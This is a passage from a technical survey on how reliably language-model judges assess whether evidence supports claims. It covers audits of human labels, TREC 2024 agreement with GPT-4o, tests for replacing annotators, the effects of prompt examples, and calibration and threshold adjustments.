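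Five of the paper's authors inspected these claims, two people to a claim, at about four minutes each. They judged whether the model's reasoning was correct and whether anything about it was debatable. If both people found it correct and not debatable, the original label counted as a mistake. If both found it incorrect and not debatable, the claim counted as a model error. All other claims counted as ambiguous. The two people agreed on only 52.4% of the claims in the first round. After a second look at many of the disagreements, there were 117 mislabelled claims, 159 ambiguous ones and 68 model errors. The original label was therefore wrong or ambiguous for about four out of five claims where a strong model argued well against it.

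A smaller check in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Two annotators reviewed a sample of apparent model errors, and both attributed 38% of them to wrong or debatable labels. The share is probably lower because the sample was not limited to well-argued dissent.

The mislabelled and ambiguous claims make up 16% of the sample, but Seo and colleagues warn against applying that figure to the original datasets because they had already filtered out many unclear statements and balanced the labels. The audit also misses any wrong label that all four models agreed with. It may overcount errors too, because the inspectors read the model's reasoning before deciding and their instructions encouraged them to consult ChatGPT, which may have made them too ready to side with the models.

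Most of the bad labels were "unsupported". About 870 claims had this label before the audit and only 693 had it afterwards, even though some corrected claims had moved into the group. At least a fifth of the "unsupported" labels were therefore wrong or debatable. One likely reason is that an annotator can mark a claim as supported after finding one relevant sentence, but must be sure they haven't missed anything to mark it as unsupported. The models' leniency may also exaggerate the imbalance, because lenient models mostly challenge "unsupported" labels.

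Machine labels can have a similar imbalance. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) had annotators use only the supplied evidence to review labels from VeriScore, an automatic factuality metric. On claims where the annotators agreed with each other, they confirmed 97% of the "supported" labels but only 65% of the "unsupported" ones.

This affects how to read the evidence that judges are too lenient. Eleven of the 14 datasets come from LLM-AggreFact, which Godbole and Jia used for their tests. Some of the claims labeled unsupported that GPT-4 Turbo accepted in those tests were probably supported.

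### Four kinds of ambiguity

Seo and colleagues put the ambiguous claims into a set called GrayFacts. They corrected the wrong labels among the remaining 1,590 claims to form ClearFacts. They then sorted the GrayFacts claims by the main source of doubt, with 2.5% classed as "others".

| Kind | Share | What the evidence contains | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual | 37.7% | An account of a fashion photographer, giving only the surname Richardson | Terry Richardson is a famous fashion photographer |
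| Linguistic | 29.6% | A betting company's comment on its tweet: "It was a joke, and no offense was meant" | The company apologises for the tweet |
| Knowledge | 20.1% | A table of a language's consonants that includes the phonetic symbol ɲ | The language uses the Spanish ñ |
| Numerical | 10.1% | An average weight of 197.9 pounds for American men | The average is around 198 pounds |

Better instructions could settle many of these cases. Rules on rounding and partial names would settle the claims about weight and Richardson, respectively. The claim about ñ fails if annotators may not use outside knowledge, although someone who knows phonetics might use that knowledge without noticing. The tweet is harder, because careful readers can disagree about whether the company's comment amounts to an apology, and a single label hides the disagreement in such cases.

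### How the audit changed the rankings

The table shows macro F1 for six of the nine judges that Seo and colleagues compared, with each judge's rank among the nine. The last column shows the share of GrayFacts claims that each judge accepted, calculated from their results for each kind of ambiguity. The general-purpose models received only instructions; adding labelled examples to the prompt improved nearly all of them.

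| Judge | Before the audit | ClearFacts | GrayFacts | GrayFacts claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1st) | 86.0 (1st) | 26.7 | 56% |
| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 (2nd) | 81.2 (5th) | 30.9 | 56% |
| o1 | 72.7 (3rd) | 85.4 (2nd) | 9.4 | 86% |
| R1-Qwen2.5 32B | 70.8 (4th) | 82.9 (3rd) | 8.7 | 84% |
| R1-Llama 3.3 70B | 69.7 (5th) | 81.7 (4th) | 11.1 | 82% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.0 (9th) | 67.2 (9th) | 13.5 | 89% |

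MiniCheck, a small model trained for this task, fell from second to fifth. Its exact rank means little, since it was half a point behind the fourth judge and level with the sixth. Its position relative to o1 changed more substantially, from 0.7 points ahead to 4.2 points behind.

The selection method may have exaggerated that change. Seo and colleagues excluded from the ranking the four models that had flagged the labels, but o1 comes from the same company as two of them and may make similar judgements. If MiniCheck alone was right about a claim and the label was wrong, nobody inspected the claim, and MiniCheck's correct answer was counted as an error. However, two people had to agree before a label changed, so the models' judgements alone did not change the labels.

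On GrayFacts, o1 scored lower than Llama 3.1 8B, a far weaker model. Seo and colleagues suggest that this is because the source datasets label ambiguous cases differently. A simpler explanation for much of the result is how the claims were selected. A claim could enter GrayFacts only if a strong model had disagreed with its original label, and judges were then scored against those same labels. Any judge that reasons like those strong models will therefore appear to be wrong. Random guessing would match about half the labels, but o1's score implies that it matched fewer than a fifth. A weaker model makes more mistakes of its own, and some of them happen to match the labels here.

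MiniCheck and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored higher because they were stricter. Most GrayFacts claims were labeled "unsupported", so these two judges, which rejected 44% of them, matched more labels than judges that rejected fewer than 20%. The difference between 9.4 and 13.5 amounts to a few claims and is not evidence that the small Llama model handles ambiguity better.

Comparing judges with each other does not require human labels. o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict on 85.3% of ClearFacts but only 69.2% of GrayFacts.

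### Assessors and GPT-4o at TREC 2024

The TREC study by Thakur and colleagues is much larger and didn't select claims by whether a model disputed them. It covered 45 submissions on 36 topics. Assessors from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) compared each sentence of an answer with the first passage it cited and chose full, partial or no support. GPT-4o did the same. On 22 topics the assessors chose labels without seeing GPT-4o's, and on the other 14 they saw its label and could change it. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the published counts and percentages.

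| | From scratch | Editing GPT-4o's label |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence–passage pairs | 6,742 | 4,165 |
| Same label | 56% | 72% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| Same answer to "is support full?" | 74% | 82% |

Much of the disagreement involved partial support. Assessors working from scratch labelled 25% of pairs as partial support and GPT-4o labelled 36%, but both gave that label to only 12%. In another 15% of pairs, GPT-4o's label was partial support and the assessor's was no support. Some researchers handle such borderline cases by collecting human judgements on a continuous scale instead of in categories.

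How lenient GPT-4o appears depends on whether a benchmark counts partial support as acceptance. When partial support counted, GPT-4o accepted 60% of the pairs that the assessors rejected. When only full support counted, it wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected pairs at similar rates, with a sensitivity of 74% and a specificity of 73% against the assessors' labels.

*Peerify* (2026), a benchmark that checks claims made in peer reviews, found much higher agreement but the same trouble with the middle category. Its automatic labels matched the human consensus on 90.3% of 300 claims. The mismatches mostly involved "partially supported", and on only three claims did one label indicate clear support and the other clearly no support.

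Thakur and colleagues had another person judge from scratch 537 of the pairs on which GPT-4o and the original assessor disagreed. Where the original assessor had also worked from scratch, the new judge agreed with GPT-4o on 51% of pairs and with the assessor on 31%. Where the assessor had edited GPT-4o's labels, the figures were 52% and 37%.

These percentages apply only to pairs on which GPT-4o and the assessors disagreed. If we assume that the new judge's labels are correct, and that GPT-4o and the assessors were right whenever they agreed, then in the from-scratch condition GPT-4o was right on about 78% of all pairs and the assessors on about 70%. Assuming they were right whenever they agreed can overstate both figures, because people and models can make the same mistake.

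The new judge may have been more lenient than the assessors, as well as more careful. The judge rated 50% of the disputed pairs as full support, while the assessors had rated 47% as no support. A lenient reader will agree with a lenient model more often even when nobody has misread anything. Thakur and colleagues also had Llama 3.1 405B judge the disputed pairs, and it agreed with GPT-4o even more than the human judge did, with a kappa of 0.60 in the from-scratch condition. This adds little evidence, because the two language models may share the same habits. It would be a better test to have several people judge the pairs using an agreed rule.

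GPT-4o and the assessors agreed more closely when ranking whole systems, with a Kendall's tau above 0.79 between their rankings in both conditions. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* reports the same pattern for an open model, GPT-OSS 120B, whose support scores ranked systems much as the NIST assessors did but varied more on individual queries.

### Editing the model's labels

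Showing assessors GPT-4o's label probably inflated their agreement with it, but the TREC study doesn't establish by how much because the two conditions used different topics. The 14 topics with edited labels may have been easier. If both sets of topics were equally hard, seeing the label removed more than a third of the disagreements.

GPT-4o said "full" and the assessor said "none" for 5.9% of pairs when assessors labeled from scratch, and for 6.3% when they edited the model's labels. Assessors were thus still willing to overrule the model when they thought it was badly wrong. The extra agreement with editing came from a drop in less extreme conflicts, where a suggestion can most easily change the assessor's decision.

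Controlled comparisons show that a language model's suggestions influence human annotators. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), experts' annotations matched a model's 43.9% of the time when they worked alone and 71.5% when they could see its suggestions. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), all five members of a crowd were more likely to agree when a model's labels were already filled in. The second study concerned subjective labelling, where suggestions may have more influence than on a factual question about a passage.

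Labels don't necessarily get worse when people agree more with a model, because the model may point out evidence they missed. Huang and colleagues had specialists review verdicts and reasons from increasingly capable models over four rounds, and accuracy on hidden claims with known answers rose from 60.8% to 90.9%. Stronger models and repeated review both contributed to the gain.

Model-suggested labels that people have edited can therefore be good for a benchmark but a poor test of the model that suggested them. Estimating that model's sensitivity or specificity requires labels from people who have not seen its verdicts. To measure the influence of the suggestions, researchers could randomly assign annotators to label the same pairs of claims and evidence with or without them.

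### When a model may replace a person

A 56% agreement rate between a model and human labels could be poor or excellent, depending on how often two people would agree. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) provides a rule for this comparison, which tests whether the model matches a group of annotators about as well as one of the group's members does. The rule requires at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items.

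The test leaves out one annotator at a time. For each claim, it calculates the share of the remaining annotators who agree with the model and the share who agree with the person left out. Let $\rho^f_j$ be the proportion of claims on which the model does at least as well as annotator $j$, and $\rho^h_j$ the proportion on which annotator $j$ does at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both. The model beats annotator $j$ if a paired t-test supports

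$$\rho^f_j>\rho^h_j-\varepsilon.$$

After a correction for running several tests, the model passes if it beats at least half of the annotators.

The margin $\varepsilon$ allows for the money and time that a model saves. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers. These margins are generous enough that a judge that passes may be somewhat worse than a person but worth using for the savings. For example, suppose a judge matches the group better than each of three experts on 10% of claims, worse on 25%, and equally well on the rest. The difference is 0.15, which is inside the expert margin. The judge would fail with 100 claims because the estimate is too uncertain, but it would pass with 500 claims at the same rates.

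Calderon and colleagues also prove that, for categories such as "supported" and "unsupported", the ideal judge under their test always gives the annotators' majority answer. A model can do better than any single annotator by avoiding individual mistakes. But if most annotators overlook the same sentence in the evidence, a judge that finds it scores worse than they do.

An uneven mix of labels can also let a weak judge pass. Experts rated the news summaries in SummEval from 1 to 5 for consistency, meaning faithfulness to the article, and gave a 5 in 89% of cases. Mistral 7B, the weakest model on most of the other datasets, passed the test because it also gave mostly 5s. Other models gave a 5 only about 30% of the time and failed. A judge that gave every summary a 5 would probably do well too. Calderon and colleagues propose giving rarer labels more weight in such cases.

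The original test needs the same people to label many of the same items, which is often impractical. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, remove this requirement. Their method repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the model's label, and compares the agreement among the three before and after. Agreement, $R$, is Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when everyone agrees. The model passes if the data show, at the 5% significance level, that

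$$R_{\text{mixed}}>R_{\text{human}}-0.1\,(1-R_{\text{human}}).$$

If human agreement is 0.60, for example, replacing one person may lower it by up to 0.04.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset with step-by-step reasoning, and in 95 with the best prompt for each combination. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt. ChaosNLI, where people decide whether one sentence implies another, is one of the datasets most similar to judging whether evidence supports a claim. Human agreement on ChaosNLI was only 0.28, and replacing one human label with Gemini 3.1 Pro's raised it to 0.31.

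One dataset, CIFAR-10H, has known correct answers, so it can be used to check whether passing is related to accuracy. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. However, the task was to name the object in a small photograph, and people agree on that far more often than on borderline claims.

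Passing the test is weak evidence that a judge is good when human annotators barely agree with each other. In simulations, even random answers began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. A judge can also pass by following the majority when annotators apply different standards. If most annotators allow ordinary inference and a few insist on explicit wording, a judge that allows inference may pass while one that insists on explicit wording usually fails, even if the benchmark's written rule favours explicit wording.

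Neither test can be run on the TREC 2024 labels, because each pair had only one human label, apart from the re-judged disputes. The agreement rate between two NIST assessors is unknown, so GPT-4o's 56% may be close to it or well below it.

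## What examples in the prompt change

A zero-shot judge relies only on written instructions, which don't specify how to label many borderline claims. A few-shot prompt adds example claims with their evidence and the labels that people gave them. This makes the prompt longer but requires no training, so the model's weights stay the same.

Even experts sometimes need worked examples to agree on a standard. In *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), 11 annotators, most of them specialists in detecting hallucinations, marked errors in machine-written summaries. They had definitions and a practice round, but their agreement in the first full round was sometimes no better than chance. After they discussed the summaries they disagreed on, their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) reached 0.75 for summaries labelled "consistent" or "unwanted" (a clear, unwelcome hallucination).

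Examples can show a judge what the annotators count as supported. If the prompt labels the claim that "severe" damp closed the Harrow Street library as unsupported, the judge can infer that an adjective missing from the passage matters. If "The library lends books" is also labeled unsupported, the judge can infer that even common knowledge needs support from the passage. Examples also show the judge how to format its answer, which makes the verdict easier for a program to read.

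Some examples in the prompt may only change how readily the judge accepts claims, which is the preference $b$ in the earlier formula. Others may help it detect an error it would have missed, which changes the evidence term $s$ for particular claims and can improve discrimination. Most studies record only verdicts, so it is hard to tell which effect the examples had.

### Nine fixed examples

Seo and colleagues gave 12 language models the same nine examples and tested them on ClearFacts, the set of claims left after their audit of human labels. They drew the examples from ANLI, a dataset of difficult entailment questions, and from synthetic claims that require facts from several documents. Three examples were attributable to their documents, three were not attributable and three were contradictory. Each included step-by-step reasoning that models such as GPT-4o had generated and the researchers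 had checked and refined.

Macro F1 rose for all but one of the models, and o1 had the highest score, at 88.7. The table shows five of the models. Its last two columns show how many of the ambiguous claims in GrayFacts each judge accepted, calculated from the results for each kind of ambiguity. To test whether the choice of examples mattered, Seo and colleagues made four more sets in the same way and tried them on four models.

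| Judge | Zero-shot F1 | F1 with nine examples | F1 with four other sets | Ambiguous claims accepted, zero-shot | Ambiguous claims accepted, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 85.4 | 88.7 | not tested | 86% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 83.3 | 87.3 | 86.4–87.4 | 85% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 82.0 | 86.0 | 85.3–85.9 | 86% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 81.2 | 83.9 | 83.5–84.7 | 85% | 79% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.2 | 73.9 | 73.4–75.1 | 89% | 63% |

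The choice of examples made little difference, since each model's scores with the four other sets were within two points of each other. But all the sets came from the same two sources and had the same balance of labels, so this doesn't show that any nine examples would work.

The examples may not account for the whole effect either, because the two prompts also had different instructions. The zero-shot prompt asked models to accept a claim if the document "strongly implied" it. The few-shot prompt told them to use only information in the document and to reject a claim if any part of it was missing. The stricter rule could explain much of the drop in accepted ambiguous claims. Running the few-shot instructions without the examples would separate the two effects, but Seo and colleagues don't report such a test.

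Greater strictness helps a lenient judge but can harm one that is already strict. The results for individual datasets imply that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the model that got worse. It accepted 56% of the ambiguous claims without examples, far fewer than the judges in the table, and 39% with examples. Its macro F1 on SciFact, scored against the original labels, fell from 88.6 to 80.0.

The gains also depended on the kind of evidence. On the 11 datasets from LLM-AggreFact, o1's macro F1 rose from 85.4 to 90.9. On CoverBench, where the evidence includes financial tables and structured data, o1's score fell from 81.9 to 78.5, and o3-mini and Qwen2.5 32B also lost more than three points. Seo and colleagues suggest that a few examples can't cover such varied formats.

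### FaithJudge: examples about the same article

Tamber and colleagues' method, FaithJudge, gives the judge other summaries of the same article as examples. It uses FaithBench, which by then had 75 articles, each with ten summaries by different models. The prompt for judging one summary includes the article and the other nine summaries with the annotators' notes. The annotators marked each suspect passage, linked it to the relevant part of the article, and labelled it "unwanted", "benign" (unsupported but true or sensible) or "questionable" (open to dispute).

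The table compares FaithJudge with the best of three zero-shot prompts for each model. The scores are balanced accuracy on summaries that annotators labelled consistent or unwanted.

| Judge | Best zero-shot prompt | FaithJudge |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 68.8% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.9% | 79.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.6% | 77.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 64.3% | 73.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 57.9% | 71.9% |
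| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.9% | 60.8% |

Five of the six models improved by 8.9 to 15.2 points. Llama 3.1 8B didn't improve, although the similarly sized Qwen model gained 14 points and Llama had improved with Seo and colleagues' shorter, general examples. A majority vote among several models did no better than o3-mini alone.

The o3-mini judge's verdicts on all 750 summaries show where it still went wrong.

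| Annotators' label | Accepted by the judge | Rejected by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 176 | 27 |
| Benign | 50 | 34 |
| Questionable | 29 | 38 |
| Unwanted | 74 | 322 |

On the consistent and unwanted summaries, its sensitivity was 176/203, or 87%, and its specificity was 322/396, or 81%. Tamber and colleagues swap these two terms because they treat a hallucination as the thing to detect. In the terms used here, they found that adding examples raised specificity notably and lowered sensitivity slightly, so the judge caught more unsupported summaries but wrongly rejected a few more sound ones. Their graph runs to ten examples, but the tenth is the annotated summary that the judge is assessing, so the ten-example result isn't a fair test.

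The examples didn't teach the judge to recognise harmless outside knowledge. When Tamber and colleagues asked it to choose between "consistent", "benign" and "unwanted", it labelled only 10 of the 84 benign summaries correctly and called 51 consistent. The annotators also found this category difficult and had low agreement on it.

### Why the same article helps more

Suppose an annotator has marked "reopened in 2020" as an error in one summary of the Harrow Street passage and linked it to "June 2021". If another model makes the same mistake, the judge can recognise it from the note. An example about a different library would show only that wrong dates count as errors, and the judge would still have to find this one. Notes on the same article therefore give the judge some of the answers as well as a standard for what counts as an error.

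The nine labels might also help in ways that have little to do with reading the article. If annotators rejected eight of the nine other summaries, the article is probably hard to summarise, and a judge could guess that the tenth summary is wrong too. Only 27% of FaithBench summaries were fully consistent, so the examples might also make the judge more likely to reject a summary. A test with the same mix of labels but examples from other articles would help measure these effects. Tamber and colleagues didn't run one, so their results don't show how much of the 15-point gain comes from using the same article.

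The gain was also large partly because Bao and colleagues kept only articles where automatic detectors disagreed about at least seven of the ten summaries, which left a lot of room for improvement. Tamber and colleagues also tried FaithJudge on RAGTruth, which has responses from six models to each source. On summaries, balanced accuracy rose from 80.3% with a zero-shot prompt to 84.9% with FaithJudge. It rose from 81.6% to 85.4% on answers to questions, and from 75.1% to 85.1% on descriptions of businesses written from structured data.

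Choosing examples that merely resemble the new case may not work as well. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Es, 2025) compared fixed, random and similar examples for nine judges on about 200 answers, which the judges marked against an expert's list of required points. Similar examples did better than fixed ones for only three judges, and better than random ones for only four. Grading against a list is a different task from judging support, and with so few answers many of the differences could be chance. Still, the results give no sign that similarity alone reliably helps.

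FaithJudge needs human notes on every article, so it suits a leaderboard that reuses a fixed set of articles, but it can't check an answer about a new document. It may also help less with new models if they make mistakes that none of the annotated summaries contain. The same group of annotators labelled both the examples and the test summaries, so the results measure agreement with that group's standard, including any mistakes they tended to repeat.

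### The balance and order of examples

Examples can shift a judge's threshold just because one label appears more often among them. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) tested this with Llama 3.1 8B by changing only the four examples in the judge's prompt. The judge saw a question about a video, a reference answer and a model's answer, and decided whether the two answers matched. It never saw the video, so it was not judging whether the video supported the model's answer.

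The table shows the results for 200 answers from NExT-QA, a set of questions about everyday videos. Two people judged the answers, Claude Opus 4.7 decided when they disagreed, and 56.5% of the answers were accepted. The last three columns are calculated from the published error counts.

| Examples labelled "yes" | Answers accepted | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
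| 1 of 4 | 58.0% | 73% | 62% | 68% |
| 2 of 4, set A | 55.5% | 63% | 54% | 58% |
| 2 of 4, set B | 55.0% | 68% | 62% | 65% |
| 3 of 4 | 86.0% | 94% | 24% | 59% |

With three "yes" examples, the judge accepted almost everything. Its balanced accuracy was about the same as with set A, but a benchmark using it would have reported a score 30 points higher. On MSVD-QA, a second set of video questions, the judge's acceptance rate with the same examples was 83.0%, compared with 63.5% for people. Examples skewed equally strongly towards "no" had no such effect on either dataset.

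Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already leaned towards "yes", so the "yes" examples pushed it further while the "no" examples only cancelled the lean. The figures don't fit this well, because with balanced examples the judge accepted slightly fewer NExT-QA answers than people did. They also didn't record the probabilities of "yes" and "no", which would have tested the idea directly. They tested only one set of examples tilted towards each answer, and the set with three "yes" labels also had a different mix of question types. The jump in acceptance is large enough to take seriously, but it is too early to conclude that "no" examples are harmless.

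In both studies of support, the judges became stricter when the prompt included examples. Six of Seo and colleagues' nine examples had a label that counts as unsupported, and most of the FaithBench examples contained errors. Ahmad and colleagues' results suggest that having mostly "no" examples may not be the reason, but they tested one small model on a different task.

Results are especially unpredictable when the prompt contains very few examples. When Ahmad and colleagues used a single example, the share of accepted answers on the full NExT-QA test ranged from 53% to 71%, depending on the example. With four examples, it ranged from 54% to 58%, excluding the set with three "yes" labels. The model that answered the questions also saw the examples in these runs, so some of the variation may come from different answers rather than a different standard of judging. Ahmad and colleagues recommend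 balancing the labels and averaging over at least four sets of examples.

They kept the order of examples fixed because earlier research had found that order alone could change a model's accuracy by up to 30 points on other tasks. Neither Seo and colleagues nor Tamber and colleagues report a separate test of order. Benchmark designers could easily check for this problem by running the same examples in several orders and counting how many verdicts change.

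Examples also help some models and harm others. In Es's test, fixed examples raised o3-mini's F1 from 87.4 to 95.8 but lowered GPT-4o-mini's from 84.5 to 79.8 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's from 89.5 to 80.8. Llama 3.1 8B gained more than o1 from Seo and colleagues' prompt, so Es's conclusion that larger reasoning models benefit most isn't a general rule.

Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, found a similar dependence on the model when four open judges rated texts from 1 to 5. They compared nine ways of prompting, including one with high- and low-quality examples. The choice of prompt by itself explained 1.2% of the variation in scores, and the combination of prompt and judge explained another 5.6%. Examples that work for one judge therefore need retesting when a benchmark changes its judge.

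### Confidence with examples

Seo et al. and Tamber et al. scored the models' verdicts but not their confidence, so the gains they report are in agreement with human judgments. The evidence on probability calibration comes from other tasks and is much less encouraging.

*On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' stated confidence with and without three examples in the prompt. On trivia questions, the examples worsened the Brier score for all three models tested, most clearly for Qwen3-8B, whose score rose from 0.246 to 0.272. On school mathematics problems, they improved the score for all three models, but by less than 0.003.

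Adding more examples doesn't steadily improve the calibration of token confidence either. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal, 2026) measured this on tasks such as detecting toxic comments and deciding when to use a software tool. Accuracy usually rose with more examples, but calibration error moved erratically. On the tool task, calibration error rose while accuracy stayed about the same.

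Dhar and colleagues use the examples in the prompt as a small test of whether a model's confidence is justified. The model processes its prompt in order, so software can record which label it would predict for each example before it reaches the correct one. A separate small model, trained on other tasks and other language models, uses these results to adjust the confidence in the final answer. For Gemini 2.5 Flash with randomly chosen examples, this cut the average calibration error from 0.122 to 0.045. The method needs token probabilities, and Dhar and colleagues didn't test it on judging whether evidence supports a claim.

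*Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (Abbasli, Wang and Toyoda, 2026) compares a wider range of models, but they answered questions from memory instead of checking claims against evidence. The table shows the results on TriviaQA with ten examples in the prompt, with and without written reasoning. Confidence is the probability the model gave to its own text, adjusted for length, and AUROC measures how well it separates right answers from wrong ones.

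| Model | Calibration error | AUROC | Calibration error with reasoning | AUROC with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.05 | 53 | 0.09 | 54 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.04 | 62 | 0.03 | 70 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.31 | 55 | 0.41 | 63 |
| GPT-4 | 0.10 | 79 | 0.22 | 57 |
| GPT-4o | 0.09 | 77 | 0.03 | 61 |

There are no matching results without examples, so the table can't show what the examples changed. Ten examples don't guarantee good calibration, since the calibration errors without reasoning still range from 0.04 to 0.31. Llama's error was only 0.05, but its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance. Its Brier score was 0.286, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by giving every answer a confidence of 0.5.

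Examples may do more to teach a model how to use a scale than to improve its ranking. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) tests this on a distant task, predicting how well a reading question separates stronger from weaker students. With four examples, GPT-5.5's predictions moved closer to the true values on average, and the overall correlation rose from 0.13 to 0.26. But among questions written for the same level of language learner, the correlation fell from 0.10 to 0.04. If judges of support behave the same way, examples could correct inflated confidence without helping the judge decide which of two similar claims has better evidence.

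### Examples with images and video

No one appears to have published a test of whether examples improve a judge that decides if images or video support a claim. Ahmad and colleagues' answers came from videos, but their judge read only text. The closest evidence, from vision-language models that answer questions or write captions, is mixed.

Vision-language models can learn from the text of an example while making little use of its picture. In *What do vision-language models see in the context?*, dos Santos, Colombini and Avila (2025) tested seven models on image captioning and found that they attended mainly to the text in the examples. Training models to follow instructions made them better at following instructions but could make them rely less on examples. In *Mimicking or Reasoning*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) took examples from a different dataset than the test questions. Accuracy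 often fell as they added more examples, and the models tended to copy the examples' answers. A judge that copied answers would repeat the examples' verdicts without checking the new evidence.

Video examples seem harder for models to use than written ones. In *Demo-ICL* (2026), models answered questions about how to carry out a procedure after receiving a text or video demonstration. All the models did better with the text. Video demonstrations gave only limited gains, and InternVL-3, Qwen2-VL and Ola did worse with them. However, these demonstrations explained a procedure, while a judge's examples would show where to draw the line between supported and unsupported claims.

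Other results are more hopeful. *Reflective Dialogue between Teacher and Solver Agents for Video Question Answering* (2026) describes VideoICL, an earlier method that picks similar examples, uses the model's confidence to decide whether to try again, and significantly improved accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of video. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) reports that examples can help models set aside expectations from their training. A judge must do the same when an image contradicts what it learned in training. The experiments used up to 32 examples, with balanced labels where possible, and tested ten different sets for each number of examples so that the result did not depend on a single lucky set. A study of visual judges could use the same design.

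Visual examples also take up a lot of room in the prompt. If each video needs 32 frames, nine examples from other videos add 288 frames, which may leave room for only fewer or smaller frames of the video the claim is about. FaithJudge's approach would avoid this, because nine annotated summaries of that same video would add only text. But the judge could also match a new claim to the summaries without using the video, so a test of this approach should include a run with the annotated summaries and no video.

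## Adjusting scores without retraining the judge

Examples take up room in the prompt and can change a judge's verdicts in unexpected ways. Adjusting the judge's output instead leaves the model and prompt unchanged. Most adjustments need a calibration set, which is a sample of claims that both people and the judge have labelled. Some adjustments improve probability calibration and others improve human alignment, but few improve discrimination.

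### Choosing a threshold

The simplest adjustment changes only the threshold. Researchers run the judge on the calibration set, sort the claims by confidence, and try a threshold $t$ between each pair of neighbours. They keep the one that agrees best with people, for example

$$\hat t=\arg\max_t\ \frac{\text{sensitivity}(t)+\text{specificity}(t)}{2},$$

and apply it unchanged to new claims.

Suppose a judge gives five supported claims confidences of 0.98, 0.96, 0.95, 0.91 and 0.88, and five unsupported claims 0.93, 0.84, 0.80, 0.72 and 0.60.

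| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Agreement with people | Kappa | Share reported as supported | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0.0 | 100% | 92 |
| 0.86 | 100% | 80% | 90% | 0.8 | 60% | 92 |
| 0.94 | 60% | 100% | 80% | 0.6 | 30% | 92 |

Changing the threshold changes human alignment a great deal, but AUROC stays at 92 because 23 of the 25 pairs of supported and unsupported claims remain in the right order. No threshold can reject the unsupported claim scored 0.93 without also rejecting the supported claims scored 0.91 and 0.88.

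The threshold that performs best on a small sample does so partly by chance, so researchers should measure agreement on claims they didn't use to choose it. Even with 50 unsupported claims, a measured specificity of 80% has a standard error of about 6 percentage points.

A benchmark can also choose a threshold that limits one kind of error. Take the $n$ unsupported claims in the calibration set, sort their confidences from lowest to highest, and accept a new claim only if its confidence exceeds the one in position

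$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil .$$

If new unsupported claims are exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that a new one is equally likely to fall anywhere in the confidence ranking, the judge will accept at most a share $\alpha$ of them on average. With 99 unsupported claims and $\alpha=0.1$, the threshold is the 90th-lowest confidence. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) uses this approach, known as conformal calibration, to flag hallucinations, with about 600 hallucinated examples per dataset. The guarantee doesn't cover sensitivity, the share of supported claims the judge accepts, so a judge no better than chance can meet it by rejecting about 90% of the supported claims too. *Hallucinations Leave a Grounding Signature* (2026) instead limits wrong rejections, with a threshold that keeps a chosen share, from 70% to 98%, of the objects that really are in an image.

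### Rescaling the confidence

Temperature scaling and Platt scaling start from the log-odds of the judge's confidence, $z=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and compute

$$p_{\text{temp}}=\sigma\!\left(\frac{z}{T}\right),\qquad p_{\text{Platt}}=\sigma(az+b),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Software finds the values of $T$, or of $a$ and $b$, that minimise the log loss on the calibration set,

$$-\frac1N\sum_i\bigl[v_i\log p'_i+(1-v_i)\log(1-p'_i)\bigr],$$

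where $v_i$ is 1 if claim $i$ is supported and 0 otherwise, and $p'_i$ is the adjusted confidence. With $T=2$, a confidence of 0.99 becomes 0.91 and 0.90 becomes 0.75. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that this single number was often the most effective correction for a neural network's overconfidence.

Temperature scaling never moves a confidence across 0.5, so it can't correct a judge that leans towards "supported". Platt scaling can, because $b$ shifts all the log-odds by the same amount. With $a=0.5$ and $b=-1$, a confidence of 0.90 becomes 0.52 and 0.80 becomes 0.42, so a claim scored 0.80 no longer passes a threshold of 0.5. A confidence of exactly 1 has infinite log-odds, which is a problem for judges that are nearly always certain. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), an audit of recalibrated judges, limits every score to between 0.000001 and 0.999999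 before recalibrating.

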